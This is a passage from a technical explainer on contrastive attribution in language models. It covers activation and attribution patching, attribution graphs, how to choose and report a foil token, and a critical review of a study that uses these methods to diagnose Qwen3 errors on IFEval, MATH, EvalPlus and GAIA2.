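The circuit also shows that an attribution can pass the test on which ALTI-Logit scored perfectly without identifying the word that decided between the two names. The test counts the earlier "Mary" as the deciding word, and the Name Movers do copy it, but the second "John" determines which name they copy. If the prompt ended with "Mary gave a drink to" instead, the right answer would be "John".

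### Patching one run into another

Activation patching looks for such causes by intervening in the model. In Nanda's example, the "clean" prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the "corrupted" prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John". The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, the numbers computed inside it. She then runs it on the corrupted prompt, replacing one activation with its stored value and letting the computation continue. If the preference moves from "John" back towards "Mary", that activation carries information about who is giving the bag. Nanda patched the residual stream at each layer and position. In the early layers, the information was at the repeated name. It moved to the last token around layers 7 and 8, where the S-Inhibition heads are.

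Such an experiment contrasts two prompts, which differ in who gives the bag, and two outputs, "Mary" and "John". Either contrast can be changed without the other. If the prompts stayed the same but the foil were "the", the experiment would measure how the giver's name affects the choice between "Mary" and an ordinary word. If the outputs stayed the same but the corrupted prompt were about three other people, it would measure the effect of removing both names. A report that a head "matters for choosing Mary over John" is therefore incomplete unless it states the second prompt. The result doesn't show the effect of anything the prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

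Lipton's original condition requires a separate history in which the cause is missing. A single prompt doesn't provide one, but adding the second prompt also does this, so the two runs correspond to Smith and Jones.

Wang and colleagues used a variant called path patching to find heads that affect the output directly. They replaced a head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a prompt with three unrelated names, while holding the other heads fixed.

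Activation patching takes one forward pass for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once with a gradient:

effect of patching a ≈ sum over k of (a(k) in the clean run − a(k) in the corrupted run) × g(k),

where g(k) is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to a(k) in the corrupted run. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so testing each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

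The formula resembles gradient times input and likewise assumes a constant gradient. Nanda found the estimates decent for small pieces, such as one head's output, but bad for the whole residual stream. He recommends using the method to find candidates to test with real patching.

### Attribution graphs

A head or neuron can do many unrelated jobs, so a high score for it may explain little. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the MLPs' outputs using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Sparse autoencoders are similar but reconstruct their own input activations.

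To explain an output, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed at their values in the actual run. The direct influence of one feature on another, or on a logit, then becomes linear:

influence = activation of the source feature × connection weight.

The resulting attribution graph runs from the input tokens through features to the output, with error nodes for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. A full graph can have millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes all but the most influential parts. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Tan and colleagues build comparable graphs from AttnLRP relevance to study benchmark errors.

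The transcoder is an approximation. On prompts that an 18-layer test model had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, swapping in its largest transcoder left the top prediction unchanged only half of the time. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly on the prompt being studied, but it doesn't guarantee that the computation works in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check graphs by changing features and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. The two agreed in most respects.

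The graphs show what information attention moved but not why, which is a more serious gap for contrastive questions. In the Mary and John circuit, the repeated "John" affects the output by changing what the Name Movers attend to. A graph for that prompt would show that the model copied "Mary" but would probably miss why it copied "Mary" rather than "John". Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, lists a newer tool that adds attention to the graphs.

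*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open library that builds attribution graphs for openly available models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that building a graph takes from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. By default, the library explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. It treats each token as a separate target, and the foil may not be among them.

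Hanna and colleagues write that the library can also explain the difference between two logits. According to the project's release notes (Decode Research's *Releases*), however, this became possible only with version 0.4.0 in February 2026. Users can now choose any direction to explain, including the target's output vector minus the foil's, and PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page for version 0.5.0 still lists this option. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds similar graphs for another direction, to explain how strongly a concept is present in the residual stream.

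Using the difference as the target should also help pruning keep the features that favor one name over the other. A feature that raises "Mary" and "John" by 4 points each looks important in a graph of either name, while pruning might remove one that raises only "Mary" by 0.5. In a graph of the difference, the first feature has a direct influence of zero, and the second still has one of 0.5.

In one test, Hanna and colleagues used an intervention to check a graph. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, completed "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin" at a probability of 44%, and the graph contained features for Texas. "Sacramento" was below 3.6%, so "Austin" led it by more than 2.5 logits. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their values on a similar prompt about Oakland. "Sacramento" rose to 30% and "Austin" fell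 to 9%, a lead of about 1.2 logits for "Sacramento". Interventions this large show that the features can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence about how much the Texas features contributed at their normal strength.

### Contribution and causal effect

Direct logit attribution and attribution graphs measure contribution, which is what a component added in the actual run. Patching and ablation measure causal effect, which is how the model's output changes when the component's output is replaced. The two can differ widely, as they do in the Mary and John circuit.

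When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little took over the copying, and head 10.7, which had lowered the difference, now raised it. The researchers suspect this is due to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and so favors backup components. The Name Movers' contributions were real but poorly predicted the effect of removing them.

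The S-Inhibition heads do not have large direct effects on the logits, because they act through the Name Movers. But when Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs carrying the opposite information about which name was repeated, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, meaning the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Chen and colleagues address this second problem by tracing contributions back through what heads attend to as well as what they copy. They ran their method on 100 of these prompts, starting from the Name Movers. Among the attention heads after the first layer, S-Inhibition heads typically ranked first for influence on the Name Movers' queries. The method needs no patching, and its scores can predict causal effects well. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, cutting a component's connections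 to later layers generally did more damage the higher its score, with rank correlations within layers of 0.72 to 0.96.

But components in the first layer also got high scores, whether or not the prompt involved the task. Chen and colleagues tested this with control prompts in which no name was repeated. The components that Wang and colleagues had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the traced influences 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls than on the original prompts, while the first-layer components appeared about as often on both. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer components to a bias term, a constant that a model adds whatever the input. Comparing the output with a foil does not remove their scores, because Chen and colleagues traced influence from heads inside the circuit, where there are no two outputs to subtract.

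However, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small needs its first MLP to do the task well, though it can lose any other single MLP. Like the oxygen in Lipton's fire, the first MLP seems to be necessary for any answer without explaining why the answer is "Mary" rather than "John". Contribution scores from one prompt could not have shown this, because separating the background from the task required a control prompt. Such controls don't always exist. Chen and colleagues had none for a second task, in which GPT-2 has to produce a number larger than one that appears in the prompt, so they could not make the same check there.

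## Choosing the alternative to compare with

The methods described so far all assume that the foil has already been chosen. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and many newer models have more than 100,000, so we can ask tens of thousands of contrastive questions about a single output. The answers can be quite different, as they were for "crying" and "walking".

This freedom lets an analyst pick a foil because she likes the result. Suppose again that a model falsely writes that a program "passed" its tests, and she suspects that the user's remark "I really need this to work" caused the error. She could compare "passed" with "failed", "crashed", "ran" and "might", then report only the foil for which the remark scored highest. That attribution may be accurate, but her readers wouldn't know that the remark scored low for the other three. Following a rule for choosing foils makes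 this harder, although each of the usual rules can mislead in a different way.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one property, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) defines it as two strings with the same intended meaning, one of which contains exactly one error. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" don't qualify, because the second has several errors. Minimal pairs are useful because we know which property the logit difference reflects. If the two words differ only in grammatical number, the attribution should show what the model used to choose the number.

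Pairs that differ in only one property are hard to find outside grammar. "Barking" and "crying" differ in meaning, frequency and who usually does them, so an attribution that contrasts them combines all these differences. Some grammatical properties have more than two values. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) tests nouns in three cases, so each correct form has two foils, and the model has to prefer the correct form to both.

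A pair can also be unrepresentative. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) compared the small sets of verbs that researchers usually pick by hand with a list of more than a thousand. In one type of sentence, GPT-2 XL gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one for 89% of the hand-picked verbs but only 65% of those on the long list. Yet when the verbs were weighted by how likely the model was to produce them, 96% of the probability was on correct forms, because the model made most of its errors on verbs it would rarely have used.

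Another of their examples involves BERT, a model that fills in blanks. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT gives "like" a higher probability than the correct "likes". But its most probable verb is "meets", at 20%, compared with 4.8% for the incorrect "meet". An analyst who explained why "like" is more probable than "likes" would be explaining an error that BERT seldom makes in this sentence.

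Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, found the same problem in machine translation. They tested the implausible idea that English-German translation systems overuse the vague noun "Ding" ("thing"). They replaced a random noun in each correct translation with "Ding" and checked which version a small system scored higher. It scored the "Ding" version higher 5.3% of the time when people had written the translations, but 1.3% of the time when other translation systems had. Such systems very rarely produce "Ding" in this way. Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend building minimal pairs from machine-generated text, which is closer to what the model would write. If the text being explained is the model's own output, the prefix is already realistic, but the foil may still be a word the model would almost never use there.

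### The model's next choices

One way to get a realistic foil is to use the token that the model ranked second. Ross and colleagues did the same with the labels of text classifiers. The analyst doesn't need to know the right answer or choose the foil by hand. But the second-ranked token is often not an interesting alternative. Suppose that in the names task the model ranks "Mary" first and "the" second. With "the" as the foil, the attribution would show why the model produced a name at all, not why it produced "Mary" rather than "John". And if the second and third tokens have nearly equal logits, a rounding error can change which one is the foil, and therefore which question the analyst is asking.

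*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an image classifier. Given a photograph of several instruments, the classifier gave a probability of 84% to "cello", 8% to "acoustic guitar", 4% to "banjo" and 2% to "violin". The guitar is a different object in the photograph, so comparing "cello" with "acoustic guitar", the second most likely label, mostly shows where the cello is. To learn why the classifier called that object a cello, we have to compare "cello" with "violin", which came fourth.

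Xie and colleagues group labels that often appear together among a classifier's top predictions. They first compare the groups with each other, then the labels within each group. The same approach could work for a language model. We could first ask why GPT-2 produced an "-ing" verb rather than another kind of word, and then why it produced "barking" rather than another "-ing" verb.

### Pairs the model often confuses

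Yin and Neubig used a corpus to find half of the word pairs for their study of whether explanations help people predict GPT-2. They first measured how much probability the model gives to token b in places where the text actually has token a:

confusion(a → b) = (1/N) × sum of p(b) over all positions where the next token is a,

where N is the number of sentences in the corpus. The confusion score of the pair is the smaller of the two directions:

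C(a, b) = min( confusion(a → b), confusion(b → a) ).

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences. "Son" occurs 20 times, and the model gives "brother" an average probability of 0.10 in those places, so the confusion from "son" to "brother" is 20 × 0.10 / 1,000 = 0.002. "Brother" occurs 10 times, and the model gives "son" an average probability of 0.30 there, so the confusion from "brother" to "son" is 0.003. The pair's score is the smaller of the two numbers, 0.002, which excludes pairs with high confusion in only one direction. For example, a model may give "the" some probability in many places where the text has "violin", but it will rarely give "violin" much probability where the text has "the".

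In Yin and Neubig's list, "wine" and "grape" scored 0.0106, "son" and "brother" 0.0027, and "summer" and "winter" 0.0003. These scores are hard to compare because the formula divides by the number of sentences instead of by how often each word occurs. If "son" and "brother" were both ten times as common, their score would be ten times as high, even if the model were no worse at telling them apart.

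The score is an average over a corpus, so words the model often confuses may not be serious alternatives in the prompt under study. For example, "brother" may have had almost no probability in this sentence. The list also includes "fast" and "super", which wouldn't be natural alternatives in most sentences. True synonyms would tend to score highly too, but the analyst seldom wants to explain a contrast between them.

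### A correct answer from elsewhere

To explain an error, the natural foil is the token that would have been right. Tan and colleagues look for it among the model's ten most likely tokens. If none of those would plausibly lead to a better answer, they look at the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and if that fails, they choose a token by hand. When several candidates would work, they take the one the original model ranked highest. In their main analysis, they also require that the foil actually lead the model back to a correct answer.

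Using the correct answer as the foil assumes that somebody knows it and that the error comes down to one token. It can mislead when the foil comes from outside the model. For example, a larger model might begin its correct answer with "First", where the smaller one begins a wrong answer with a number. The attribution would then reflect both the mistake and a difference in style. The smaller model might also give the foil a very low logit because it hasn't learned the answer. The scores for the input words may then explain little about the error, since nothing in the prompt could have supplied the missing fact. Taking the highest-ranked candidate helps, as it favours foils that the model nearly produced. For longer responses, analysts can instead sample the model repeatedly and compare the original response with the samples.

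### Synonyms, spellings and split words

A logit difference compares two specific strings, but the analyst usually wants to compare the ideas they express. For example, Yin and Neubig's foils for "black" include "Black" and "BLACK", and an attribution that contrasts "black" with either one would explain only the model's choice of capitalization.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes how the wording of an alternative can reverse an apparent preference. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A." Different names for the same country share a limited amount of probability, and "U.S. of A." gets little of it because it is rare. The model's information about the two populations is the same in both comparisons. An attribution for "Canada"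 rather than "U.S. of A." would therefore mostly reflect the rarity of the phrase.

They correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". For two answers A and B, the corrected preference is

log( P(A given question) / P(B given question) ) − log( P(A given neutral prompt) / P(B given neutral prompt) ).

Subtracting the second term improved the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on one multiple-choice test, OpenBookQA, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but reduced it on another, ARC Easy, from 73.5% to 63.3%. The subtraction may reverse the preference, but it doesn't change the attribution scores of the question's words, because the second term doesn't depend on the question.

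*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the probabilities of synonyms can't change which listed answer comes first if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, leaving 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

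The bound is useful because complete lists of synonyms are rarely available. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that they could often satisfy it by putting the answer choices and an example or two in the prompt. With two examples and a model trained to follow instructions, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the answers. But the new prompt changes what we are explaining, and it made some models less accurate.

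Words that span several tokens cause a different problem. If a model splits both "whirlpool" and "whirlwind" after "whirl", the two words have the same first token, and the logit difference at that position is 0. The contrast appears one token later, when "whirl" is already part of the prefix. Even if the first tokens differ, each may begin many words, so the logit of "whirl" doesn't measure a preference for "whirlpool" alone. Newman and colleagues avoided this by keeping only verbs whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens, which left 1,265 of 3,562 verbs for GPT-2. Such a filter favours common words, so the results may not hold for rare ones. The alternative is to score the whole word by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

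### Foil clusters

Many foils lead to nearly the same contrastive question, so Yin and Neubig tried to sort them into groups. Their targets were the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech, and their foils were the 10,000 most frequent items in the vocabulary. For each target, they drew 500 sentences from Wikipedia articles and computed a contrastive explanation for every foil in every sentence, or 5 million explanations per target. They joined each foil's 500 explanations into one list of numbers and clustered these lists with k-means, which divides items into k groups so that each item is close to the average of its group. Two foils are in the same cluster if the same input words help the model rule them out.

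They did this for GPT-2 with gradient norm and gradient times input. They left out erasure because of its cost, although a single set of erasure passes would have covered all 10,000 foils. Several clusters matched familiar grammatical distinctions:

| Target | Some foils in one cluster | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| he | she, her, herself, hers | gender |
| page | tabs, pages, icons, boxes, doors | number (noun) |
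| go | causes, looks, needs, makes | number (verb) |
| man | fruit, ship, acid, glass, water | animacy |

The clusters reflect more than similarity between word embeddings. The nearest neighbours of "she" in GPT-2's embeddings include "he", "they" and "we", but its cluster contains only female pronouns. "Black" had one cluster of colours and another of words like "Asian", "English" and "American", which correspond to two senses of the word. An analyst explaining why GPT-2 wrote "black" could ask two clearly different questions by taking one foil from each cluster.

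Yin and Neubig also looked at which input words led the model to choose a target over a cluster of alternatives. Names like "Veronica" helped GPT-2 choose "girl" over male names, while words describing human actions, such as "invented", helped it choose "girl" over words for objects. When GPT-2 produced a pronoun of the wrong gender, the influential words were often gender-neutral names, or names and pronouns of the opposite gender.

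The clusters only partly match grammatical categories. The cluster of inanimate foils for "man" also contains "mouse" and "fish", and Yin and Neubig found no cluster that separated singular from plural pronouns. Gradient times input is also noisy, as the verb agreement tests showed.

With gradient times input, the target affects these clusters only through the choice of sentences. Each foil's list of numbers is the target's scores minus the foil's scores. The target's scores are the same for every foil, so they cancel when k-means compares two foils. They don't cancel with gradient norm, which is not linear.

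### Comparing sets of tokens

Instead of choosing one foil from a cluster, we can use all of it. Let A be a set of acceptable targets, such as "black", "Black" and "BLACK", and let B be a set of foils. The probability of a set is the sum of its tokens' probabilities, so the preference for A over B is

D = log P(A) − log P(B)
= log( sum over a in A of exp(z(a)) ) − log( sum over b in B of exp(z(b)) ).

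The softmax's denominator cancels, as it does when comparing two tokens. If each set contains only one token, D is the ordinary logit difference. Xie and colleagues use the same formula to give a group of image labels a single logit.

To attribute D to input words, we need its gradient. The gradient of log(f) is the gradient of f divided by f, and the gradient of exp(z(a)) is exp(z(a)) times the gradient of z(a). The first term of D therefore has the gradient

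sum over a in A of [ exp(z(a)) / sum of exp(z) over A ] × gradient of z(a).

The fraction in brackets equals p(a) / P(A), the token's share of its set's probability. Treating B in the same way gives

gradient of D = sum over a in A of (p(a) / P(A)) × gradient of z(a) − sum over b in B of (p(b) / P(B)) × gradient of z(b).

The gradient is the average logit gradient in A minus the average in B, with each token weighted by its probability. A spelling that the model would almost never use has almost no effect on the result. For erasure, we have to compute D with and without the word instead of averaging the tokens' scores, because removing a word changes the weights.

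This also shows what happens when somebody explains the log-probability of a single token without naming a foil. Let A contain only the target and let B be the entire vocabulary. P(B) is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so D is simply log p(target). Its gradient is

gradient of z(target) − sum over v of p(v) × gradient of z(v).

Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can rewrite this as

sum over v of p(v) × ( gradient of z(target) − gradient of z(v) ).

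The gradient of a token's log-probability is a sum over the alternative tokens, or foils, in the vocabulary. Each term is the gradient of the logit difference between the token and one foil, weighted by the foil's probability. An explanation of a log-probability is therefore contrastive, but it averages over every foil. Explaining the raw logit involves no comparison with a foil.

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proves a similar result for image classifiers and criticizes researchers for often not saying whether they are explaining logits or probabilities. It also considers subtracting an unweighted average of all the other classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the comparison on photographs of birds and found that this unweighted version looked almost the same as using no contrast.

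Weighting by probability made a large difference. Eriksson and colleagues took photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%, and blurred everything except the regions that an explanation marked as favouring that species. Before blurring, the species had on average 29% of the top two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 46% when the regions came from an ordinary explanation, and to 76% when they came from a weighted contrast.

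But averaging can hide the answer when one foil dominates. In the invented example of "Can you stop the dog from", suppose the only possible continuations are "barking" and three foils: "howling", "walking" and "crying". The word scores for "barking", "walking" and "crying" are the same as before. "Howling" gets 2.0 from "dog", 0.8 from "stop" and 4.0 from "from", a total of 6.8. The softmax then gives "barking" 46%, "howling" 38%, "walking" 9% and "crying" 7%. If we treat the word scores as gradient times input, we get the following results:

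| Contrast | dog | stop | from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "barking" against "howling" | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| "barking" against "walking" | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| "barking" against "crying" | 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "barking" against all three foils | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| log-probability of "barking" | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| "barking" or "howling" against "crying" | 1.70 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

"Howling" has 70% of the three foils' probability, so it gets 70% of the weight in the fourth row. The score for "dog", for example, is 0.70 × 0.00 + 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.13 × 1.70, or about 0.23. The high scores in the second and third rows have little effect on the average, because it mostly compares two noises that dogs make.

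The log-probability scores are smaller still, because the vocabulary includes "barking", and comparing "barking" with itself gives 0. This multiplies every score in the fourth row by 0.54, the probability that the model produces something other than "barking". If "barking" had a probability of 99%, the factor would be 0.01. In the last row, "howling" is grouped with the target instead of the foils, and "dog" again accounts for nearly all of the preference.

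### Reporting the foil

A contrastive explanation should at least include the foil, its rank and its probability. In the example, that would be "barking" (first, 46%) rather than "crying" (fourth, 7%). The rank and probability show whether the foil was a realistic alternative. It also helps if the analyst chooses the foil before looking at any attributions, and reports how she chose it and how many others she tried.

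The remaining check is whether the explanation stays much the same when the foil changes. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.51 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the wrong answer stayed the same. This is encouraging, but some overlap is almost inevitable because the target's own scores are part of every contrast. Words that strongly favour the target may therefore stay near the top whatever the foil. A fairer test would also count how many of the ten are also in the top ten when there is no foil. If seven or eight are, the foil contributes little to the explanation.

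Whether an explanation should still hold when the foil changes depends on the new foil. If "dog" explains why GPT-2 wrote "barking" rather than "crying", it should also explain why GPT-2 didn't write "sobbing". If it doesn't, the first result may have been specific to the word "crying". But "dog" should lose most of its score when the foil is "walking", because that is a different question. An attribution that stays the same for all three foils probably doesn't explain any of the contrasts.

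## What the method shows about real benchmark errors

Most of the prompts discussed so far are single sentences that researchers wrote to test one contrast. Tan and colleagues instead applied contrastive attribution to errors that models made on four standard benchmarks. The target is a wrong token that the model produced, and the foil is a token that would have led to a right answer. An input token with a positive score pushed the model towards the target, and one with a negative score towards the foil.

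IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword three times. GAIA2 gives a model tasks in simulated apps, such as a calendar or a file system. MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains programming problems. The models came from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, mainly the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

### Which errors qualified

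Four large language models each proposed the first token that sent an answer wrong. People then checked the majority's choice and corrected it where necessary. At least two of the four models named the same token in 74% of IFEval failures, 57% of EvalPlus failures and 56% of MATH failures. If choices up to three tokens apart count as agreement, the figures rise to between 87% and 89%. But a difference of three tokens matters, because the logit difference is measured at a single position, and the model may be choosing between quite different words a little earlier or later.

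Each case also needed a foil that led the model back to a correct answer, and the wrong token's logit had to be more than 1 higher than the foil's. About 196 of 926 failures met these conditions.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 model | Average tokens | Failures | Usable | Excluded: no clear first error | Excluded: no suitable foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 54 | 265 | 20.8% | 0% | 67.3% |
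| GAIA2 | 4B | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% | 5% | 68% |
| MATH | 0.6B | 116 | 91 | 40.7% | 6.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | 0.6B | 169 | 270 | 19.6% | 43.3% | 36.8% |

Other failures were excluded because the response never ended or the lead was too small. For three of the benchmarks, the yields and exclusions add up to more than 100%, so they probably come from different samples.

These rules favour near misses. If changing one token restores a correct answer, the model could already do most of the task. Errors that come from missing knowledge or a bad plan, or that build up over many steps, seldom qualify. A program can also be wrong because it leaves something out, which may be why so many EvalPlus failures had no clear first error. So most benchmark errors may not involve a neglected instruction, even if most of the usable cases do.

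Tan and colleagues suggest that the rule about foils could be relaxed, since other foils gave similar top tokens in the 12 cases they tried. This would include more failures, but the attributions would be harder to interpret if the model couldn't have finished the task anyway.

### The forbidden comma

In one IFEval prompt, the task is to write a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan without using commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. When the comma is the target and "and" is the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have a clearly negative score. It did in Qwen3-4B, but not in the 0.6B model. Tan and colleagues conclude that the smaller model gave the instruction too little weight.

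They also use this prompt to compare attribution methods, and credit AttnLRP with giving high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", while a plain gradient method highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". The importance of "commas" seems to conflict with the description of it as underweighted, but both could be true if the word had a large positive score, meaning it made the model more likely to write a comma. It would then have influenced the model strongly, but in the wrong direction. The distinction matters for fixing the prompt, because repeating the instruction might help if the model had neglected it, but could make things worse if the word "commas" had prompted the model to write one.

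### "First" against "<<"

Another prompt asks for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and tells the model to repeat the request first. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly. It should then have started its answer with "<<", but it wrote "First", the next word in the prompt. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for "<<", which gives odds of about 190 to 1.

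The lead looks smaller in the heatmap, which colours each input token by its score. "First" has a large positive score, but "<<" and "brackets" have substantial negative ones. The heatmap also leaves out the scores of special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text. These tokens often get very large scores, so the visible scores need not add up to the logit difference.

Tan and colleagues therefore built an attribution graph. Each node is one token's residual stream at one layer, and each connection measures how much of a later node's relevance comes from an earlier one. Finding these connections normally takes a separate backward pass for every token. Processing 16 tokens at once cut the time for a 754-token text from 2.6 seconds to 0.6, but used more memory. Tan and colleagues then removed the weakest nodes and connections, along with any that did not lead to the prediction.

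The relevance of "First" and "<<" grew at similar rates in the early layers. At layer 16, the relevance of "<<" jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First", partly because of the words "brackets such as". "First" then made large contributions in layers 18, 20 and 23, and "<<" did so in layers 22 and 24. The contributions from "First" were larger in total, so the model produced "First".

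The graph shows that the correct answer was ahead partway through the model, which the heatmap could not have revealed. But the graph doesn't show why the later layers favoured "First". The model may have gone on copying the prompt. To test this, we could change "First repeat" to "Begin by repeating" and see whether the model wrote "Begin". The choice of foil is also debatable. The prompt requires the keyword "brand" before each name, so a fully correct answer might start with "brand" instead.

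Tan and colleagues also looked for common types among 23 cases that the heatmaps hadn't explained. They grouped the graphs by how relevance built up across the layers, then by where it came from, and the two groupings agreed no better than chance. The biggest changes usually came in the last six to eight of the model's 28 layers, where Tan and colleagues recommend intervening. However, relevance at the last token grew from an average of 0.66 at the start to 18.85 at the end, so we'd expect larger changes in later layers anyway.

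### Error patterns and unexplained mathematics

Two annotators judged whether each error was explained by the heatmap, only by the graph, or by neither. The heatmap was enough to explain most IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus errors. Among the explained errors, too little weight on relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Too much weight on irrelevant tokens was also fairly common on EvalPlus and GAIA2, and the two patterns often occurred together.

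One EvalPlus problem asks for the even digits between a and b, and its examples include a case where a is larger than b. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "for num in range" and then "(a" where the solution needed "(min". The "(a" in the function's definition had a high score in Qwen3-0.6B and a much lower one in Qwen3-8B.

Many MATH errors remained unexplained. In an early check of the annotators' agreement, only 5 of 16 MATH cases counted as explained, compared with 18 of 21 for IFEval. In one MATH case, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about "1.4" and preferred 0 as the next digit to the correct 1. The prompt doesn't contain this digit, so the model has to calculate it. Scores for input tokens can't show where a calculation went wrong, and Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons instead.

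In another MATH case, the preference for the wrong answer came mostly from the start-of-text token and little from the reasoning so far. That token is the same for every problem, so the model may have favoured that answer regardless of the question, much as GPT-2 has a constant preference for "John" over "Mary".

The categories depend on human judgement. At first, the annotators agreed on whether an error was explained in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. They agreed on the pattern in only 39% of IFEval cases, when choosing randomly among three patterns would produce agreement about a third of the time. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on whether the error was explained in 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases, and on the pattern in 83% of 24. Tan and colleagues don't report repeating the check on IFEval or MATH.

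Agreement also doesn't show that the annotators were right. They knew which token was wrong and which would have been better, so they could look for an explanation that fitted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that attribution methods can give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that a word's length, capitalisation and grammatical role affect how important it looks to people, even when the scores are random. A useful control would mix in heatmaps with shuffled scores and count how often the annotators "explained" those too. Outsiders can't easily check the labels either, because the code released with the study, Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, includes no prompts or other data.

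### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval cases that the 0.6B model had failed. The larger models usually preferred the foil. The scores for the instruction were zero or slightly positive on average in the 0.6B model and clearly negative in the larger ones. Scores for the rest of the prompt and for the answer so far also became more negative. In cases the larger models still got wrong, the scores hardly changed with model size.

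They interpret this as evidence that larger models correct the errors by paying more attention to the task. But AttnLRP's scores add up roughly to the logit difference, so we would expect their total to change from positive to negative when that difference does. How the change was divided between the instruction and the other text is more informative.

The choice of cases also favours the larger models. In every case, the 0.6B model preferred the wrong token by more than 1 logit, so another model of the same size would probably have got some of them right too. A fairer comparison would include cases that the 4B model got wrong and the 0.6B model got right.

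The trend isn't always smooth, either. For one MATH problem, the average relevance across layers was 0.69 in the 0.6B model, −1.29 in the 1.7B, 0.17 in the 4B and −0.04 in the 8B. Tan and colleagues present this as an example of relevance becoming more negative with model size, but only the drop from the 0.6B to the 1.7B model clearly fits.

They also followed Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved during training. They collected IFEval errors from the copy saved after 1,000 steps of training on example answers, then examined the same token pairs in later copies. The preference for the wrong tokens fell steadily, and one of the largest drops in relevance came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. This drop came mainly from the task description and the answer so far, while the instruction's score fell more gradually. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered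 all three scores further, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had a smaller effect.

The timing of the early drop is hard to interpret. The cases were selected because they were errors at step 1,000, so some improvement by the next copy would be likely even if the model had not become better overall. Following a second set of errors, collected at a later step, would help separate the effect of training from the effect of selection.

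All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), leading models have largely saturated many classic benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. The errors that leading models still make may differ in kind from errors such as using commas when told not to.

### Hiding the highest-scoring tokens

To test whether the attributions identified tokens that mattered, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures from the four benchmarks and masked the input tokens one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. They counted how many they had to mask before the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

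| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases in which the wrong token lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

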